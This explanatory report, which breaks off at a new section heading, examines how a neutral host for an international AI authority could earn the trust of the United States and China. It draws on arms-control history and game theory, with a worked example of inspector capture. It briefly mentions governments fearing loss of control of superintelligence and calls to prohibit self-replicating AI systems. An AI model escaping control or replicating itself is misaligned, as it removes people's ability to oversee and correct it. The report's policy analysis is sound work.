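# Neutral hosts for an international AI authority: trust between rival states and the making of legitimacy

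## What would an international AI authority do, and what does it mean to host one?

An international AI authority is a proposed body that would set rules for advanced AI, check whether countries and companies follow them, or both. No such body exists as of December 2026. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a forum on AI, and China has started an organisation of its own, but no government has agreed to let international inspectors into the data centres where companies train their most capable models. Most of the computing power in these data centres is in the United States and China, which compete for the lead in AI. Before either country let an authority oversee its companies, it would want to know which country hosted the authority, which organisation the authority belonged to and who ran it.

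The idea of an international AI authority borrows heavily from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA was founded in 1957, during the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In spring 2023, three cofounders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", superintelligence being AI that far outperforms people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, as Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick recount in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Other proposals followed quickly. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Maas and Villalobos catalogued seven types of institution in 2023, and the IAEA was among the most common models for enforcement.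 Researchers have also drawn on bodies for aviation, climate science, particle physics and finance, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) documents.

### Functions, from least to most intrusive

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sorts the possible tasks into four models: a commission that builds expert agreement on risks and opportunities, an organisation that sets standards and possibly monitors compliance, a collaborative that widens access to cutting-edge AI, and a joint project for safety research. Klein and Patrick also list four functions, but theirs include collective security, which means deterring destabilising uses of AI. For the question of hosting, it is more useful to order the tasks by intrusiveness, or how much a state has to let outsiders see or decide.

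The least intrusive task is to run a forum. In *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, Kawamori (2026) reported from Geneva on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society. A state risks very little by attending such a meeting. The host only has to supply a hall and admit the delegates, and if it behaves badly, the next meeting can go elsewhere. More is at stake once members use the forum to exchange sensitive information. *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an article from the National University of Singapore, proposes an agency that would offer a "trusted forum for sharing frontier-risk information", meaning information about risks from the most capable AI models. A report of a newly found weakness is useful to attackers as well as defenders, so members would care who else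 could read it.

Another function is scientific assessment, usually modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. AI is harder to assess this way because private companies develop most of the advanced systems and, as Klein and Patrick point out, disclose too little about them, so assessors depend on what the companies choose to share. The secretariat's location matters less here than who writes the report, because a government that suspects its rival of picking the authors can ignore the report.

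A biased body can do economic harm when it sets standards and issues certificates. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for air travel, and an AI authority might do the same for the tests a model must pass before release. A standard that fits one country's products gives that country's companies a head start. Governments already fight over who leads such bodies. Klein and Patrick describe increasingly contentious elections for the leadership of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose work touches on the internet. An unfair refusal would do even more harm if a certificate were required for access to the technology itself, because it would shut a country out.

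Inspection lets outsiders see what a state would rather keep private. It is one form of verification, which means checking whether a state keeps an agreement, through visits, monitoring or technical means. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a five-phase path to an International AI Agency. National AI safety institutes first test frontier models, then build structures for sharing data and testing together. Governments next develop common safeguards at summits. In the fourth phase, the institutes compare what companies publish with independent findings and try out cryptographic methods for monitoring compliance remotely. Auditors enter data centres only in the fifth phase, after these easier forms of cooperation, and on a trial basis, to check that nobody has tampered with monitoring features on the chips.

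Inspectors would return from such visits to the authority's headquarters knowing where a country keeps its chips, how many it has and perhaps what it runs on them. A host that tapped the headquarters' communications or recruited a member of staff could pass one rival's secrets to the other. This is a form of capture, in which one party controls a body or part of its staff or information. The danger is greatest in the agreements that would most need inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is central to the draft agreement because the parties do not trust each other.

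The most demanding task is joint development, in which member states build advanced AI together. The usual precedent is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The host state of a joint AI laboratory would have the computers and the trained model on its territory, and the model is a file that a thief can copy. The host could also cut the power or send in the police, and the other members would have no comparable leverage.

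This order is only approximate. Researchers who study AI safety together using published methods need less from their host than inspectors of a military data centre would. The need for a trusted host, meaning one that each rival expects not to help the other, depends on how much damage the host could do with what the authority holds and how hard it would be for the members to move elsewhere.

### Three senses of "host"

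The host state is the country where the body has its seat. Its obligations normally come from a headquarters agreement, a treaty between the body and the state that covers immunities, premises, data and the entry of delegates.

A host institution is an existing organisation, such as a UN agency, inside which governments place a new body. The new body has a staff, a budget procedure and a membership from the start, but it also inherits the host's voting rules and disputes. Some bodies, such as the IAEA, have no host institution, but all of them need premises somewhere.

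The third sense covers the people who run the body: its director, its inspectors and the officials who decide what goes into its reports. A state may accept the city and the parent organisation but still object to the director.

A body can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another, as the UN shows. Nearly every country belongs to it, and the United States and China each hold a permanent seat and a veto on its Security Council, but its headquarters are in New York. When the Council met there on 23 September 2026 to discuss AI, the Chinese ambassador had to make China's case on the territory of its main competitor. An AI authority inside the UN would have a host institution that belongs to neither rival, but if it sat in New York, its host state would be one of them.

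The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has almost universal membership, but its seat is in The Hague, in a NATO country, and its director-general from 2010 to 2018 was Ahmet Üzümcü, a former Turkish ambassador to NATO. Russia and the United States nevertheless agreed in 2013 to have the OPCW supervise the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons. They evidently did not require a strictly neutral seat and staff for that job, although Russia's relations with the organisation later deteriorated.

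### Neutrality, impartiality, independence, trust and legitimacy

Neutrality means not taking sides in a conflict between others. In law it is the status of a state that stays out of wars. Austria, which hosts the IAEA in Vienna, declared itself permanently neutral in 1955. Its neutrality bars it from joining military alliances and from having foreign military bases on its soil.

Impartiality means applying the same rules to every party, whatever one's own ties. A proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shows how this differs from neutrality. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he proposed in the *Financial Times* in July 2026 "a US-led international forum" that would set standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis" and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules.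 Such a forum might well judge American and Chinese models by the same tests, but it could not be neutral under US leadership. China would have to trust its impartiality without proof, and China's access to the technology would depend on the results.

Independence is freedom from outside instruction. The UN Charter forbids the organisation's staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, including their own. AI companies face the same question. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council that the company had committed to embedding external evaluators, "similar to a food inspector". How independent these evaluators are depends on who pays them and who may edit their reports. An official who takes no outside instructions can still be partial.

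Trust here means only a state's belief that another state would rather keep an agreement than break it, as long as that other state expects the agreement to be kept in return. Amodei suggested to the Council that states begin with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would trust China on this ban if it believed that China would rather keep it than break it, as long as China expected the United States to keep it too. This kind of trust does not require friendship or shared values, and a state that trusts another may still want to check that it complies.

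Legitimacy can mean either the right to exercise authority or other people's belief in that right, and writers often don't distinguish the two. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Altman was talking about the right, and argued that governments accountable to their people must shape these decisions. The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, so even an authority with an excellent claim to the right would have lacked the belief of a government it needed. Legitimation is what a body or its supporters do and say to win that belief. The NUS article recommends one approach, in which a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions and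 responsible companies would start work without a universal treaty and build legitimacy as it went.

### Who is asking for such a body

The most explicit recent request from a company came from OpenAI on 8 June 2026. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not name a seat, members or a parent institution. Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

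OpenAI's later versions differ from this one in ways that matter for a host. The July proposal put the United States in the lead. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promised that the company would press for "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk and deciding when development should slow or stop. Making national rules compatible requires far less of a common institution than coordinating a slowdown does.

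Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü supported a September 2025 campaign for binding international limits on AI. The campaign named areas for prohibition, such as AI systems that replicate themselves, but no specific legal framework, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*. A year later, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) wrote in TIME, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. Üzümcü's experience running an international inspectorate, which few people have, gives the comparison some weight.

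The subject reached the top of the UN's agenda that same month. In the week of 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Guterres called for "responsible pacing", according to Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of the AI platform Hugging Face, then addressed the Security Council. Altman asked for fast incident reporting, secure channels between governments, and common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. Amodei wanted evaluation and verification systems through which states "can verify each other's commitments", as quoted by Slashdot. Most of these requests fall under the forum and standards functions, though Amodei's request for verification leads towards inspection. The requests describe tasks more than an institution, and they don't settle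 who should host one.

The United States opposed moves towards global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", in remarks reported in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology cliques that force other countries to take sides, and urged countries to promote open-source models. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

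The companies' requests are good evidence that the people closest to the technology see a need, but the authority would have to regulate these same companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists capture by industry among the dangers for any AI governance institution. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week after they first called for pacing. Some people who want strict control do not put an international body first. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, responded to the UN meetings by demanding that every country license AI companies and make them liable for harm under its own laws.

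### The case against a single body

Klein and Patrick argue that no single institution can govern AI, because the problems are too varied, the actors too many and the geopolitics too difficult. They expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping international arrangements with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, with treaties, the IPCC for science, the Green Climate Fund for money, and coalitions of cities and banks.

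They see several advantages in this for AI. Different institutions can work on science, access and military uses at the same time. Membership can vary with the task, so that a universal body handles one issue and a small group of capable states another. Work can also start with voluntary commitments, years before anyone ratifies a treaty. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position in *International Affairs*. They think much substantive cooperation is unlikely because AI is too central to competition between states and existing institutions are too dysfunctional, and they recommend strengthening the weak regime complex that already exists. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues for distributed governance partly on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose tool whose uses people are still working out.

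Klein and Patrick acknowledge that when nobody is in charge, efforts can overlap or leave gaps. Dissatisfied states can also go "forum shopping", turning to whichever body suits them or founding a competing one, which the paper regards as especially common between strategic adversaries such as the United States and China. The paper's cautionary example is cyberspace, where discord among the major powers has produced extreme fragmentation.

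They wrote in March 2024 that the search for a single institution had faded, but in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies took it up again. Their structural argument has held up better, since separate organisations could do much of what Altman and Amodei asked of the Security Council. A forum can meet in Geneva while a standards body works somewhere else, and neither needs a host that both rivals would trust with their secrets. Inspection is harder to divide. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of AI models and each recognised only its own inspectorate, neither would have a reason to believe the other's results. At least that part of a regime complex would need a single body whose findings both governments accept, and a host for that body.

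## Why does a neutral host still need rivals to trust each other?

A neutral host cannot make rival governments cooperate, so it still needs them to trust each other to some degree. Washington and Beijing might both believe inspectors from a third country outside the AI race, even if neither believes what the other says about its data centres. But the two governments have to agree on the host, let its inspectors in, believe their findings and act on them. Either can refuse at any of these steps, and is more likely to refuse if it expects the other to cheat.

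### Four chances to refuse

Rival states must negotiate to agree on a host, and adversaries often do not negotiate. Much of the debate on nuclear arms control concerns how a state can prove its compliance without making itself easier to spy on. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) raises the earlier question of why adversaries negotiate at all. A government that is sure its rival will cheat gains nothing by arguing over whether inspectors should be based in Vienna or Singapore. It may prefer no agreement, since it thinks an agreement would restrain only itself.

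Letting inspectors in is a bigger commitment, because they may learn more than the inspection requires. A state that opens its data centres hopes its rival will do the same and not use what it learns to get ahead. If the rival cheats, the state has given up secrets for nothing.

Governments can also disbelieve what inspectors find, or fail to find. In 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, although they had almost no direct evidence. Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the lack of evidence did not surprise the analysts, because Iraq had hidden its earlier programmes so well. Iraq had in fact suspended the programmes by 1996. The agencies would have presumed Iraq guilty even if the inspectorate had been more neutral.

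Even a finding that everyone believes has no effect until some government responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, a rival has little to fear from being caught. An AI authority could report a secret training run, but only states could impose sanctions or resume the AI race.

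### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

How much trust the rivals need depends on what each would gain by cheating. Game theorists model this in two ways. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other holds back, and it races whatever it expects the other to do. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it fears that the other will. Trust therefore decides the outcome of an assurance game but can't help in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

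The political scientist Andrew Kydd bases his account of trust on each side's uncertainty about the other's payoffs. In *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection 0. A trustworthy player would get at most 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner, while an untrustworthy player would get more than 1. Each player knows its own type but has to guess the other's. Two trustworthy players can therefore end up in conflict because each mistakes the other for an untrustworthy one.

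Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, a country's security is *m*<sub>i</sub> − ψ*m*<sub>j</sub>, where *m*<sub>i</sub> is its own AI capability, *m*<sub>j</sub> is its rival's, and ψ is a positive rivalry coefficient. A country that pauses to make its AI safer loses security immediately if its rival continues, while the danger from unsafe AI lies in the future. Both countries therefore cut safety work to the minimum, although both would be better off if neither did.

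*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the race to artificial superintelligence a trust dilemma, with the structure of an assurance game. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, but restraint is much better for both sides because the race is dangerous. In this model, imperfect verification is enough if it makes each state confident enough of the other's restraint to prefer restraint itself. The worse the race would be, the less confidence each state needs.

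The two models differ over what a lone winner would get. In the formula above, a lead always improves the leader's security, however dangerous its own AI is. In the assurance game, winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint, as it would be to a government that thinks it might lose control of superintelligence. The assurance game seems right for dangers that threaten the winner too, such as loss of control or a leaked method for making a pathogen. It fits less well for AI that finds targets or breaks into networks, where a secret lead is simply useful. A government may also be unsure which game its rival thinks they are playing, and a neutral host cannot resolve that uncertainty.

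### How much trust does restraint take?

Some numbers make the role of the host clearer. They are this report's own illustration and come from no published model.

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to race. A state gets 3 if both restrain, 2 if it races while its rival restrains, 0 if both race, and −6 if it restrains while its rival races. This is an assurance game, because a state does better by restraining than by racing if its rival restrains. Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 2*p*, so restraint is at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. A state that thinks its rival will probably restrain, with a 70% chance for example, will still race because the loss from restraining alone is so large.

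An inspector can reduce that risk. Let *q* be the chance that the inspector catches a cheating rival in time, in which case the honest state resumes racing and gets 0 instead of −6. Let *c* be the chance that the rival has captured the inspector, so that no warning comes. Let *s* be the cost of the secrets that a state exposes by letting inspectors in. If the payoffs from racing stay as they were, restraint pays when

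*p* − *s* ≥ 6(1 − (1 − *c*)*q*)(1 − *p*).

The left side is what a state gains from restraint if its rival also holds back, minus the harm from exposed secrets. The right side is the expected loss from undetected cheating.

| Inspector | *q* | *c* | *s* | Lowest *p* at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Competent, honest and discreet | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Competent, with an even chance of capture | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.77 |
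| Competent and honest, but exposes secrets | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Competent, may be captured and exposes secrets | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

A good inspector more than halves the trust rivals need in each other to restrain themselves. Most of that benefit is lost if the inspector has a 50% chance of being captured, or if inspection exposes secrets. If both problems are present, inspection is slightly worse than no inspection.

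Each rival makes its own estimate of *c*. Suppose an American ally hosts the inspectors, and Washington puts *c* at 0 while Beijing puts it at 0.5. If each thinks the other has a 60% chance of showing restraint, the United States shows restraint and China races. Once Washington works this out, it races too. Even if the host's inspectors are honest, that does not help while Beijing doubts it. For inspection, then, a neutral host is one for which both rivals put *c* low, and a country's legal neutrality matters only so far as it lowers both estimates.

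Even with an ideal host, the required *p* is still 0.38 in this example. The required *p* falls to zero only if inspectors catch every cheat in time, nobody can capture them and they expose nothing. If *s* reaches 1, the advantage of mutual restraint over cheating on a restrained rival, no amount of trust short of certainty is enough.

Inspection also reduces what a state can gain by cheating, a benefit the example leaves out. If a state caught cheating gets 0 instead of 2, the required *p* drops from 0.38 to 0.18. This matters even more in a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 4, restraint is never the better choice as long as cheats keep their gains. If the inspector catches 90% of cheats and they get 0, restraint becomes the better choice once *p* reaches 0.19. Inspection can thus replace much of the trust that rivals would otherwise need in each other, provided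 that both trust the inspector.

By the same kind of arithmetic, a clean report may not reassure a suspicious government. Suppose an inspector catches 90% of cheats and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, a government that had put the chance of its rival cheating at 50% would lower it to about 9%. A government that had put it at 90% would lower it only to about 47%.

### What inspection gives away

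Coe and Vaynman explain the rarity of arms control mainly by the harm a state suffers when its secrets are exposed. They begin by noting that states spent about 2.2% of the world's output on their militaries in 2016, and that rivals could save much of this money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why they don't, because a state can always prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect it.

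Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm and another that might monitor it. For a deal to hold, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state would rather comply. But it must not reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit what it learns, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep the deal. If the monitoring needed to reassure the second state would reveal more than is safe for the first, no deal is possible.

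Surprisingly, the two sides in the model could always reach a deal if monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a state would learn of a violation immediately, so it would be no worse off than without a deal, and until then both sides would save the cost of the race. The obstacle is therefore that inspectors also learn other things, which a rival can't credibly promise not to use.

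Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty without inspections, because a shipyard could not hide a battleship that took years to build. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspections because they might reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and British ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

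The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limited inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and industrial processes. Under the system they agreed on, for example, a sensor at one missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Both governments knew that some violations could go undetected, but they judged the system good enough.

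In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors had good reason to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to visit the security office that had concealed the old programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office protected his life, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, so he had reason to fear that inspections would help his enemies. When he obstructed the inspectors, American officials took it as proof that he had weapons.

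By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, AI is a difficult case. Monitoring has to be more intrusive when a capability closely resembles civilian technology or a state can deploy it quickly, and it is more dangerous when other secrets are kept at the same site. A data centre that trains a restricted model may also hold trade secrets and run military software. Large data centres are easy to see, like battleships, but a satellite image of the roof does not show what the chips are computing. Technical methods that check a computation without revealing it would serve the same purpose as the missile sensor.

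A third-party monitor is another possible solution. Coe and Vaynman write that if the monitor has full access but reports only whether a state is complying, "in principle, this averts the trade-off altogether". In practice, both sides have to trust that the monitor is able and willing to do its job. A state may fear that the monitor will conceal the rival's cheating, the danger that *c* stands for in the example above. It may also fear that the rival will penetrate the monitor and read what it has collected, which raises *s*. These fears are the strongest reason for wanting a neutral host, and they are also why a declaration of neutrality is not enough.

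### When bias makes a go-between more believable

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2002) showed that a mediator may have to favour a state for that state to believe a warning that its rival will fight. In Kydd's model, one state decides how much to concede to another without knowing how willing the other is to fight. A mediator has some information about that and can advise the first state to give way. A mediator who only wants peace would say "they will fight" whether or not it was true, because the warning makes a settlement more likely, so the first state ignores it. The state would believe a mediator who shares its interests, since such a mediator would not urge an unnecessary concession.

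Kydd compares two attempts at mediation. In 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Argentina's generals that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. They did not believe Haig, whose sympathies were with Britain, and Britain did fight. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. Russia was on Serbia's side, so Milošević had reason to believe a Russian warning that NATO was preparing a ground invasion. The contrast illustrates the theory more than it tests it, because the cases differ in other ways, including the weeks NATO had already spent bombing Serbia.

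Inspectors mostly tell each side whether the other can be relied on to comply. For this kind of message, *The Honest Broker* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A mediator who favours one side would vouch for that side even when it planned to cheat, so the other side ignores the assurance. A mediator who cares only about cooperation would vouch for everybody, so its assurances aren't believed either. Kydd finds that in a single encounter, only a mediator who would rather see no deal than see either side exploited is believable. The published version, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006), adds that such a mediator must care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and "not find conflict to be too costly".

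A country that wants the prestige of hosting an AI authority, or that badly wants any agreement between the United States and China, has a motive to overlook violations. So does a director whose job would end with the treaty. Indifference to the outcome is also a weakness in a host, although people often mistake it for neutrality. Rivals should prefer a host that would suffer if either of them secretly made a breakthrough, and that is prepared to say publicly that an agreement has failed.

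Evidence from past disputes is mixed. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues analysed contentious issues between states from 1816 to 2001 and found support for Kydd's argument about bias, but they also found ways for unbiased mediators to become credible. Third parties managed conflicts more often and more successfully if they were democracies, and if the disputants belonged to many of the same international organisations. Kydd's models also assume that a mediator can offer only words. An inspector may have seals, logs and measurements that each rival's experts can check, and better evidence of this kind makes the inspector's motives matter less.

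It may make sense for an AI authority to separate the job of passing warnings between rivals from the job of certifying compliance. Beijing and Washington might each believe a friendly government that warned them how far the other would go, but both need to trust the body that certifies compliance.

### Arms control is for enemies

Some experts would object that focusing on trust misses the purpose of arms control, because friendly states don't need treaties to stop them from arming against each other. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who gave arms control its standard definition in 1961, described it as military cooperation between "potential enemies". On this view, verification replaces trust, and requiring trust first means expecting the problem to disappear before anyone works on it.

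A good deal of history supports this view. In *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including the INF Treaty. In September 1987, three months before that treaty was signed, President Ronald Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped, because the Americans would not have bothered with a treaty if they had been certain Moscow would cheat, and would not have needed intrusive inspections if they had been certain it wouldn't.

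Shared interests can also take the place of goodwill. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers, while remaining rivals, used arms control to prevent war and to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which both feared could bring them into conflict.

But Vaynman's argument still depends on some trust in the sense used here. In her account, states that are nearly sure their adversary will cheat sign nothing. They risk a heavily monitored agreement when political change in the other country, such as a new leader, makes them less sure. She illustrates strong beliefs with probabilities of 10% and 90%, and uncertainty with 50%. In the worked example, restraint becomes worthwhile at a *p* of 0.38 with a competent and honest inspector, and at 0.86 without monitoring. A state that gave its rival a 50% chance of restraining would therefore accept a deal only with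 monitoring, and one that gave it a 10% chance would refuse either way.

The arms agreements that best fit the idea of verification without trust had little need of a neutral host. Governments relied on spies and newspapers to check the naval treaties. They relied on satellites to check the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), in 1972. A similar proposal had failed in 1964, when satellite surveillance was less advanced. Under the INF Treaty, the two rivals inspected each other. Governments could check all these agreements with their own people and machines, so they did not have to rely on a third party's honesty. An AI authority would be most useful where such methods are not enough, and there its members would have to trust the authority itself.

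Other critics think no amount of verification would help. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability and its rivals want to overturn it. The naval treaties partly support this. They held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them. But the argument is too broad if it covers every subject. A state that wants to change the world order may also want to avoid losing control of its own AI, and an agreement limited to that danger would not require it to accept the rest of the order.

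*The Manhattan Trap* takes a middle position, suggesting that verification might provide some initial trust, which then grows as each side sees the other keep the treaty. It considers the technical prospects strong and political will the bigger barrier. This account of trust seems the most plausible reading of the history, but it doesn't explain how deeply suspicious states take the first step.

### How trust can start from nothing

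Promises don't help much here, because a state that planned to cheat would make them too. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, looks instead to costly signals, which are actions that a state with hostile plans would be unwilling to take. The paper shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In its model, two states meet twice, first over something minor and then over something important. If the first stakes are too small, a hostile state also cooperates, in order to exploit the other later. If they are too large, even a well-meaning state is afraid to cooperate. At stakes in between, only well-meaning states cooperate, so each side learns which kind of state the other is. In theory such a range always exists, though the deeper the initial distrust, the smaller the stakes have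 to be.

Real people find this harder than the theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, had 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, play the game for money. Each player was told whether their own payoffs were benign or hostile, and that their partner had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being benign. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth of the second-round stakes to twice their size.

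The mechanism worked in the predicted direction. When the first stakes were lowest, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so a partner could learn little from seeing cooperation. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85% of them, but few players risked cooperating. Pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes. Even there, though, they ended in needless conflict 60 to 80% of the time when players started with low trust. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and governments with more to lose could well be more cautious than students playing for a dollar.

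The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical version of this in 1962, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. A state announces a series of small concessions, carries them out on schedule and invites the other side to respond, without making the first steps conditional on a response. It keeps enough force to defend itself and takes larger steps if the rival reciprocates. President John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. By August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Small steps had built enough trust for a ban that each side could monitor from a distance, but the treaty left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's soil.

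Repeated dealings can support cooperation even between states that would like to exploit each other. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes inviting researchers to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's last move. This kind of cooperation depends on players caring enough about future rounds for the threat of retaliation to deter cheating. In *After Hegemony*, published the same year, Robert Keohane argued that international institutions help by supplying information, making agreements easier to negotiate and linking one issue to another. A standing AI authority could do the same. But a government may believe that one successful breakout in AI would give it a permanent lead, leaving its rivals no later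 chance to punish it.

An authority could also correct misperceptions before they become entrenched. In the models in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025), public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap the parties in conflict. This suggests that a body that gives both governments the same record of an incident at the same time could be useful, even if it never inspects anything.

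Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, doubts that signals are enough. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), he argues that a suspicious government can read almost any concession as a trick, and that leaders come to see each other's signals as sincere through personal contact. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who first met in Geneva in 1985, are a leading example. But Reagan's advisers were still debating Soviet intentions almost two years later, and trust between two leaders does not restrain their armed forces. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to Lahore in February 1999 to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. Within months the two countries were fighting at Kargil, where Pakistani forces had crossed the line of control. A personal relationship may get rivals to agree on a host, but the inspectorate has to work after the leaders have left office.

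*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) describes why rivals in general struggle to reassure each other, and AI makes these problems worse. A rising power has a motive to behave well until it is strong enough not to need to, so its good behaviour now is weak evidence of how it will behave later. If the United States and China both expect AI to increase their power quickly, each has this reason to discount the other's restraint. Many cooperative gestures also make the state that offers them more vulnerable, which deters honest states as well as dishonest ones. Even when a state does make a gesture, its rival may not know the motive. China might share safety research because it fears losing control of AI, or because it wants American companies to slow down, and China could have the same doubt about an American offer.

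The best early steps are therefore ones that would set back a state that meant to cheat but would not ruin an honest one. Attending a conference is too easy to show much, while opening a military data centre to outsiders is too dangerous as a first step. Prompt reports of serious AI accidents, or joint tests of a model that a company has already released, would fall somewhere between.

A host can build its own reputation in the same way. In the repeated version of Kydd's model, a mediator that expects to deal with the same parties again has a reason to stay honest, which can outweigh a limited bias. A country or organisation that handled incident reports for several years without leaking them would give both rivals some evidence about *c* before they trusted it with inspections. It would have the most reason to protect that record if it expected more work from both rivals, and less if one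 of them supplied most of its money, trade or protection.

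## What makes states accept the authority of a body they do not control?

A government may believe an inspector's report and still refuse to do what the inspector asks. If an AI authority found that an American company had trained a model above an agreed limit, Washington might accept the measurement but deny that an international body had the right to order the company to stop. Beijing might react the same way over a Chinese company. An authority that makes rules or orders remedies therefore needs a reputation for accuracy and discretion, and it also needs its members to accept that it will sometimes decide against them.

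### The right to rule and the belief in it

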